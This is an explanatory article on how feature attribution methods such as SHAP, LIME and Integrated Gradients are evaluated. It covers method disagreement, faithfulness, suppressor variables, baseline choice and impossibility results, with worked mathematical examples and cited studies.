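# Evaluating Feature Attribution: Ground Truth, Synthetic Data and Transfer to Real Data

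## What feature attribution does and what it means to check it

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much that feature mattered to the prediction. If a model predicts diabetes from a patient's record, the features might be glucose level, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and age, and glucose might get the highest score. In an image the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and in a text they are words. Data scientists use the scores to debug models, look for bias, and explain decisions to customers and managers.

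A feature attribution method easily produces scores for any model and any input, but the scores are hard to check because no dataset lists what they should be.

### Models, predictions and attribution vectors

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a prediction $f(x)$, a number such as a patient's probability of diabetes. A local attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one score per feature. A positive score usually means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score that the feature lowered it. The attribution is called local because it applies to a single input, and the same model can give another patient different scores.

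Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for features being absent. Common choices are all zeros, the average of the data, or a blurred copy of an image. With a baseline in place, one can ask that the scores add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes it as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target. Completeness fixes only the total, and the methods differ in how they divide it among the features.

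### How the common methods produce scores

The simplest method scores each feature by its gradient, the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ at the input, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Input times gradient multiplies this rate by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Both methods take little compute, but they depend only on the model's behaviour near $x$, so they can mislead where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the feature responsible for the whole increase looks almost irrelevant.

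Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, it returns the full 0.993. Its scores always satisfy completeness.

Other methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and records how much the output falls. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores.

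SHAP also removes features, but in every combination. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Begin with all features absent and add them one at a time in some order, noting how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

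Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Absent features take baseline values or values drawn from the data. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. In practice, people use KernelSHAP, which samples combinations of features, or TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

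### A worked example

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, the input $x = (1, 4)$ and a baseline of zero for both features. The output is $0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9$.

The gradient is $(0.7, 0.3)$, so $x_1$ ranks first. Input times gradient is $(0.7, 1.2)$, so $x_2$ ranks first. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion also give $(0.7, 1.2)$, since in a linear model a feature adds the same amount regardless of the other features' values. LIME can give either result. If it makes its copies of the input by adding a little noise to the raw values, the fitted coefficients are $(0.7, 0.3)$. If it switches features on and off against the zero baseline, they are $(0.7, 1.2)$. Both results ignore the penalty that LIME usually adds to limit the number of features in its linear model.

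This model has only two weights, and both are visible, yet the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. This is because the gradient measures the effect of one more unit of a feature, while input times gradient measures how much of the 1.9 came from that feature's present value. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. Recording $x_2$ in units four times as large changes its value to 1 and its weight to 1.2, so the gradient also ranks $x_2$ first.

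### Disagreement on real predictions

The same thing happens with real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the study that gave the problem its name, and 21 of them had often seen methods conflict over a single prediction. Nearly all of them accepted that the raw numbers would differ, since LIME coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. They objected when the methods disagreed on which features mattered most, on the order of those features or on their signs. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

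Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures, such as the share of the top features that two explanations have in common and the share that also hold the same rank. They then applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. These were the methods above except occlusion, plus SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single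 pixels.

On the COMPAS data, the methods disagreed in the pattern we would expect from the two-feature example. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups consistently disagreed. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from how each method defines its scores, and more careful computation would not remove it.

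When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

A newer case shows how much can hang on that choice for one person. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, took a neural network that predicts diabetes and explained a single positive prediction with gradients, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. The four explanations differed. Under SHAP, glucose was the strongest reason for the positive result and BMI counted against it. Under Integrated Gradients, glucose and BMI both counted towards diabetes, and blood pressure counted against it. A patient who wanted to know whether their weight had contributed to the result would get opposite answers. (SHAP comes out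 best on AXE, the score that Rawal and colleagues propose for choosing among explanations.)

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing labels

Settling such a conflict requires testing faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects the model's own behaviour (some papers call it fidelity). Asking a doctor which explanation makes the most sense would instead test plausibility, which is how well the attribution matches what people would expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that doing so is dangerous.

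An attribution can be faithful to the model but implausible to a human expert, or the reverse. If a model has learned to recognise a disease from a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves on the image, a faithful attribution highlights the mark, and a radiologist would find that absurd. A faithful attribution can also give a high score to a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. An attribution is plausible but unfaithful if it highlights the tissue a radiologist would look at when the model does not use that tissue.

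Testing whether explanations help people does not show whether they describe the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

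A developer can check a model's accuracy because the diabetes dataset records whether each patient had the disease. The developer holds some patients back from training, runs the model on them and counts how often the prediction matches the record. The record exists independently of the model, so any two developers can score their models against it. Rawal and colleagues cite ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, as an example of how such benchmarks have driven progress in AI. Attributions can't be checked this way because the diabetes dataset doesn't record how much BMI contributed to the network's output for each patient.

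Experts cannot supply the correct attribution scores either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Experts can say which features should matter for diagnosing diabetes, but a model can be wrong, or right for odd reasons, and its users need an explanation just as much in those cases.

Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that propose explanation methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence that its method worked, and one in seven ran a study with users. Other papers measure a proxy for faithfulness, such as whether the output changes when the highest-scoring features are deleted, but each proxy relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because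 conclusions about it vary across tasks and models.

### Many good models, and inputs that no model has seen

Another difficulty in almost every attempt to test attributions is that a dataset rarely singles out one model. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) summarises his argument: an analyst cannot tell which of the good models generated the data.

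Explanations can differ between models even when the attribution method and the prediction are the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept only the test cases where all five gave the same prediction, and compared their SHAP rankings. The rank correlation fell below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

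Thackshanaramana explains that gap by the type of model. Some of it may come from the measurement, since the study used exact TreeSHAP values for the trees and sampled KernelSHAP values for the logistic regression. The gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 in a repeat on five datasets with LIME, which handles both kinds of model in the same way. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximation, which smooths the differences away, but the experiment does not establish which explanation is right. Either way, two conflicting attributions for two different models may both be faithful, each to its own model, so a test of faithfulness has to hold the model fixed.

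The other difficulty is that attribution methods often evaluate the model on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in its training data. Training constrains a model's output on inputs similar to the training data. On other inputs the output may be arbitrary, and two models that agree on every real patient can differ widely there. Setting BMI to zero creates an input that matches no living person. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square can produce a kind of image that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from an all-zero baseline can pass through regions with no data at all. The attribution scores then depend partly on model behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

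The tests have the same problem. If the model's output drops when the top-scoring features are deleted, those features may have been important, or the output may have dropped because the altered input was so unusual.

### What is at stake

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. Thackshanaramana's results on COMPAS data show what could go wrong. For defendants whom two models both rated high-risk, prior convictions received the largest share of the attribution under one model (38%), and age did under the other (42%). Suppose the court uses the model that relies most on age, but a faulty explanation names prior convictions. An odd-looking explanation would have raised questions, but courts weigh prior convictions every day, so the judge has no reason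 to doubt this one. The defence checks the criminal record for errors, and nobody asks whether a person's age should count against them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case.

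## Whether an attribution should describe the model or the data

Ground truth is the reference attribution against which researchers compare a method's scores. It can record which features influence the model's output, or which features are related to the target, the real-world quantity that the model predicts. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the two and choose the first, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. Other researchers reply that most people who read an attribution want to learn about the target.

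For a network that predicts diabetes, an attribution could describe whether the model's output would change if it received a different BMI, or whether BMI and diabetes are associated in patients. The answers often agree, because training pushes a model towards informative features. They differ when the model leaves out an informative feature, such as BMI when waist circumference already supplies the same information, or when it uses a feature that carries no information about the target. Even the most accurate model possible sometimes has to use such an uninformative feature.

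### A perfect model with a useless feature

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example. The feature $X_2$ is independent of the target $Y$, so knowing $X_2$ does not help anyone guess $Y$. The other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The model

$$f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y$$

is always right, and both of its weights are 1.

If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 5$, then $X_1 = -4$ and the model returns $-4 + 5 = 1$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$, which ranks the two features equally. Input times gradient gives $(-4, 5)$, and so do Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a baseline of zero. The useless feature, $X_2$, gets the larger score, and the informative one, $X_1$, appears to count against the correct answer.

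$X_2$ is a suppressor variable. It earns its weight by cancelling the part of $X_1$ that has nothing to do with $Y$.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a medical case. A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and what they eat that morning is unrelated to whether they have it.

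At a reading of 129, the probability of diabetes is above 99% if $C$ was 10, because healthy patients would then average 89 and diabetic patients 129. If $C$ was 100, the averages would be 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%. A good model therefore has to use $C$. But for this example Martin and Haufe compute a negative Shapley value for a large breakfast, which a reader could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

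Suppressors are probably common. Haufe and colleagues mention a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs.

### The same effect with noise

In most real data the cancellation is only partial. Haufe and colleagues also give a noisy example, in which $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and

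$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. $X_2$ is nothing but noise. Because it is correlated with the noise in $X_1$, though, it helps to estimate how far that noise has moved $X_1$ away from $Y$. The best linear classifier has the weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, \frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1 / s_2)^2}}.$$

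The factor $\alpha$ only scales the weight vector to length 1. The best estimate of $H_1$ from $X_2$ is $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,X_2$, and the classifier subtracts this estimate.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with variances of 0.8 for $H_1$ and 0.5 for $H_2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about $(0.70, -0.71)$, so the useless feature's weight has the opposite sign to the informative one's and is $0.8 \times \sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.01$ times its size. $X_1$ alone classifies about 87% of cases correctly and $X_2$ alone 50%, but together they reach 97%.

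Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's, as Wilming and colleagues note.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to have the statistical association property. A method has it if a non-zero score always indicates a statistical association between that feature and the target:

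$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". This is a minimum requirement, because it does not specify how large a score should be and it allows a method to give an informative feature a score of zero.

Most popular methods fail even this requirement. The table shows their results for the best classifier in the noisy example, with the variances and correlation above. Any non-zero result for $X_2$ is a violation.

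| Method | How it scores a feature | Result for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | −0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Pass the output back through a network layer by layer | Reduces to the weight, −0.71 |
| LIME | Weight in a local linear fit | Roughly proportional to −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Average slope times the feature's value | −0.71 $x_2$ |
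| Partial dependence | Average output at a given value of the feature | −0.71 $x_2$ |
| SHAP, absent features drawn independently | Average change in output when the feature arrives | −0.71 $x_2$ |
| SHAP, absent features drawn to fit the known ones | Average change in output when the feature arrives | Non-zero, and depends on $x_1$ too |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that flips the prediction | Changes $X_2$ as well as $X_1$ |
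| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error after removing the feature | 0.25 |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among inputs that share the feature's value | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of the M-plot's averages | 0 |

Pixel flipping is also a widely used test of faithfulness. Removing $X_2$ makes the classifier worse, so an attribution method scores higher on the test if it highlights $X_2$. A developer who relies on the test will not discover that $X_2$ is unrelated to the target.

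The methods that give $X_2$ zero all use the correlations in the data, and they need some such information. Suppose the model is again $f = X_1 + X_2$ and the input is $(-4, 5)$, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent and $Y$ is their sum. $X_2$ is then informative. A method that uses only the model and the input must return the same scores as before, so it cannot describe the data correctly in both cases. Haufe and colleagues extend the point to models that people regard as transparent. Anyone can read the weights of a linear model, but the same weight may add information about the target or remove noise.

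Using the data is not enough by itself, as the second SHAP entry in the table shows.

### Diagnosis, discovery and intervention

Haufe and colleagues consider three uses of attribution scores, all of which need information about how the data arose. They argue that a method without the statistical association property is unreliable for each use.

When attributions are used to diagnose a model, a radiologist may reject a good cancer model because the attribution highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, even though the model uses that tissue only to remove noise from the relevant region. Diagnosis is harder with protected attributes. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using a link between sex and job performance in the training data, or it may be correcting a test whose results are shifted by sex for reasons unrelated to performance. If $X_2$ in the minimal example stands for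 sex and $X_1$ for the test result, the model's output is independent of sex. Deleting $X_2$ because of its high attribution score would leave the model with only the biased test result.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions can at least separate a harmful shortcut from a harmless nuisance. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helped predict the class. In the second, they put it on half of each, and in the third they left it out.

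The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. But five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images for all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to conspicuous structure.

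Some of the highlighted watermarks may still have been faithful to the model. A watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one, and the scores of the networks trained without it fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images carried it. The highlighting is still a poor basis for diagnosis, because a developer looking at it could not have told which network had the shortcut.

The problem affects scientific discovery more directly. A biologist who trains a model on thousands of genes and follows up the highest-scoring ones expects them to be related to the disease, but some may only help the model remove noise from measurements of other genes.

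The third use is choosing an intervention. In both of Haufe and colleagues' examples, $Y$ helps to cause $X_1$, and changing either feature has no effect on $Y$. A counterfactual explanation may still include changes to both. Making those changes helps someone who only wants a different output, such as an applicant assessed by a bank's credit model. In intensive care, the aim is to keep the patient alive, so lowering the predicted risk does not help if the actual risk stays the same.

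### Why an auditor may still want to see the suppressor

The counterargument is that the model does depend on $X_2$. If the instrument that measures $X_2$ breaks and reports 0, the model in the minimal example returns $-4$ when the right answer is 1. Someone who can falsify $X_2$ can make the model return any value. An attribution that assigns zero to $X_2$ would hide both risks from an auditor.

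It would also hide that relying on $X_2$, which has no information about the target, makes the model fragile when conditions change. The classifier in the noisy example is right 97% of the time because the noise in the two features is correlated. If it moves to a hospital with different equipment and the correlation disappears, its accuracy falls to about 81%, below the 87% it could have reached using $X_1$ alone.

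Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the features the model uses, and that most existing methods are designed to supply one. But they argue that a regulator or a doctor still cannot learn from the list why the model uses a feature. They also question what "using" a feature means, because the output in the minimal example is statistically independent of $X_2$.

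Both sides are right about the minimal example, because they have different changes in mind. If $X_2$ rises from 5 to 6 in the world, $X_1$ falls to $-5$ and the output stays at 1. If somebody edits only the spreadsheet entry for $X_2$, from 5 to 6, $X_1$ stays at $-4$ and the output becomes 2. Attribution methods that alter one feature at a time measure the effect of the edit. An auditor worried about faulty sensors or fraud needs to know that effect, unlike a doctor deciding on a treatment.

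Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build their ground truth by making edits of this kind to synthetic inputs. They score each part of an input by how much the model's output falls when they remove it. They object to benchmarks that define importance independently of the model, since the model may have learned something else. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, their definition gives $X_1$ a score of $-4$ and $X_2$ a score of $5$ in the minimal example. A benchmark based on association with the target would give $X_2$ a score of zero. An attribution method can therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other even when neither benchmark contains a mistake.

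The statistical association property also has a weakness, because it is applied to each feature separately. If $Y$ is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise, each coin is independent of $Y$, so neither can receive a non-zero score under the property, even though together they determine $Y$. Martin and Haufe acknowledge the general problem that features in combination can carry information that no single feature carries, so measuring their importance one at a time is not enough.

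### True to the model or true to the data

The same dispute had already arisen over Shapley values, because there are two common ways to fill in the features outside the known set $S$. The interventional version draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. The observational version, also called conditional, draws them from cases that match the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

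The notation $do$ means setting the features in $S$ to those values and breaking their link with the other features. If a patient's known BMI is 40, the interventional version may combine it with the waist measurement of a very thin person, while the observational version uses waist measurements from people with a BMI of 40.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference on a United States health survey. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out BMI. Interventional Shapley values gave BMI zero credit, while observational values gave it some because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. That looks like an error if the aim is to describe the model. Chen and colleagues point out that crediting an unused feature could also help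 reveal a model that reconstructs a sensitive attribute from other inputs, although a simple correlation analysis would do that too.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application, and tests this with two examples. For a bank's loan model, it ranks each applicant's features by each kind of value, then sets the top features to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This is expected, because observational values can give credit to features that have no effect on the output.

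The other example used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking included more of the 40 genes at every position in the list. A biologist would want to know about a gene the Lasso dropped if it is as good a candidate as the one it kept.

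Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and found that it too reflected the correlations better. Changing the model can therefore achieve some of what changing the attribution method does.

According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and co-workers recommend the interventional version in almost every case because the observational version treats association as causation. Aas and co-workers prefer the observational version for risk management because the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. A compromise keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to realistic combinations. In fairness auditing, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial and computes both versions for a model that predicts income.

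Being true to the data in this sense does not remove suppressors. In the minimal example, suppose $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $X_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. For the input $(-4, 5)$, the interventional Shapley values are $(-4, 5)$ and the observational ones are about $(0.42, 0.58)$. The observational values look more reasonable, but they still give more than half the credit to $X_2$, the useless feature. This is because learning $X_2$ reveals $Y$ once $X_1$ is known, and the Shapley value gives $X_2$ credit for that.

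### Removing suppressors from the scores

Martin and Haufe propose a causal correction, which they call cc-Shapley. It replaces the model's output with the target and measures what a feature $X_j$ adds when someone sets the features in $S$ by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

It then averages these terms with the usual Shapley weights. In the breakfast example, a glucose level set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so $C$ scores zero. $C$ still helps in judging a glucose reading, but that benefit now counts towards $G$. Both coins keep their credit. In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign.

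The method requires the analyst to know which variables cause which, but most real datasets have no reliable causal graph. It also requires fitting two models for each combination of a feature and a context. Because it explains the target, it reveals little about how a particular trained network behaves.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduced PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It stays closer to the model and needs no causal graph. PatternLocal builds on Pattern, an older method for linear models that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the minimal example, the output equals $Y$, so its covariance with $X_2$ is zero.

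To apply this to a non-linear model, PatternLocal starts with a linear explanation around one input, for example from LIME, with weights $w$. It calculates the linear prediction $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for the training examples and gives more weight to those close to the input. It then regresses each feature on $\tilde{y}$, and the slope becomes the feature's score:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

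The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby examples. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because an estimate based on the true label would describe the task rather than what the model had learned. The method still mixes the two kinds of ground truth, since a feature the model never uses can get a high score if it is correlated with $\tilde{y}$.

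Their toy example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a nuisance $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. A perfect classifier can compute $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. When $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 3$, the gradient of this product is $(2, 1, -1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ looks as important as $x_2$. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $(2, 1, 0)$.

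The derivation of the exact zero assumes that features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole dataset, which is reasonable only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, and PatternLocal returns nearly the same proportions as the original linear explanation.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of synthetic images in which planted shapes determine the class. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods. It also beat the other attribution methods when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and spatially correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters that ignore the model did as well or better. In a separate test, the researchers raised the share of correlated noise, which creates suppressors, and PatternLocal's performance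 stayed about the same while the other methods got worse.

These results may overstate how well PatternLocal works. The researchers tuned its settings over 200 trials to match the known positions of the shapes in validation images, and someone explaining a real model would not have that information. They tuned LIME the same way, but LIME had one setting to adjust, while PatternLocal had four and several of the other methods had none.

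PatternLocal's results were weaker on real brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance each method assigned would have to move to match the lesions, so lower scores are better. Over the whole image, PatternLocal scored 0.166, barely better than LIME at 0.171 and well behind Integrated Gradients at 0.101. They argue that users look mainly at the strongest highlights, and when they kept only importance scores above 0.9, PatternLocal came first with 0.102, against 0.166 for Integrated Gradients. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, though the latter figure varied greatly from scan to scan.

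## Why a fully known model does not settle the correct attribution

An auditor who wants attributions to describe the model, not the data, might expect to read the correct scores off the model's formula. That fails even for a formula as short as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

The output is 1 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, and there are several reasonable ways to credit the features for the difference.

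| Question about a feature | Calculation for $x_1$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall if we remove it? | $\max(1,1) - \max(0,1) = 0$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| How far does the output rise if we add it alone? | $\max(1,0) - \max(0,0) = 1$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| What does it add on average, over both orders? (Shapley value) | $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

All of these calculations are correct. Each feature is sufficient by itself for an output of 1, so neither is necessary. Integrated Gradients does not resolve the disagreement, because its straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the maximum has a kink and therefore no gradient.

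Completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output, rules out $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It still allows $(1, 0)$ or $(0.3, 0.7)$. If we also require features that play the same role to get equal scores, only $(0.5, 0.5)$ is left.

A drawback of this answer is that the Shapley values are still $(0.5, 0.5)$ if we replace the maximum with the minimum. Removing either feature now lowers the output by 1, and adding either alone does nothing, so the first two rows of the table swap their results. With inputs of 0 and 1, the Shapley values alone therefore cannot show whether an alarm sounds when either of two sensors triggers (the maximum) or only when both do (the minimum).

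### The baseline changes the scores

Changing only the baseline can change the scores, even though the model is still the maximum and the input is still $(1,1)$. If the baseline is also $(1,1)$, removing a feature replaces a 1 with a 1, so every score in the table becomes zero. If the baseline is $(2, 0)$, the output falls from 2 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the Shapley values are $(-1, 0)$.

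An attribution therefore explains the difference between two outputs, one of which comes from a baseline input that the analyst chooses. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices, including random draws from the training data and stand-ins suited to the type of input, such as a paraphrase of a sentence. The choice can matter a great deal. Integrated Gradients multiplies each average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, so with an all-black baseline image it gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the classifier recognises crows by their black feathers.

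Averaging the scores over many baselines avoids relying on a single one, but the analyst still has to decide which baselines to include. In the example above, giving equal weight to $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ produces Shapley values of $(0.25, 0.25)$. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline along with the scores.

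### What completeness and linearity do not guarantee

Researchers often justify SHAP and Integrated Gradients by the mathematical properties these methods satisfy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether two of those properties help answer users' questions. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chances, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction. Both questions are about how the output responds when one feature changes near the current input.

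One of the properties is completeness, which here means that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over a distribution of baselines. The other is linearity. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, a linear method gives feature $j$ the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

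The theorem requires two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value $x_j$, and the baseline must sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition.

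Now pick any two behaviours near $x$, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". A user sees the attribution and has to decide which one the model has. Specificity is the probability of deciding correctly when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

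$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

A one-feature example shows the idea of the proof. Let $x = 1$, let the baseline be 0, and compare

$$f_A(z) = z, \qquad f_B(z) = \begin{cases} 1.5z & z \le 0.8 \\ 2 - z & z > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But near $x = 1$, raising the feature raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers the output of $f_B$. The general proof similarly keeps whatever behaviour the user cares about near $x$ and changes the model far from $x$ until the average output over the baselines produces the desired score. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the model can ignore all of them except one.

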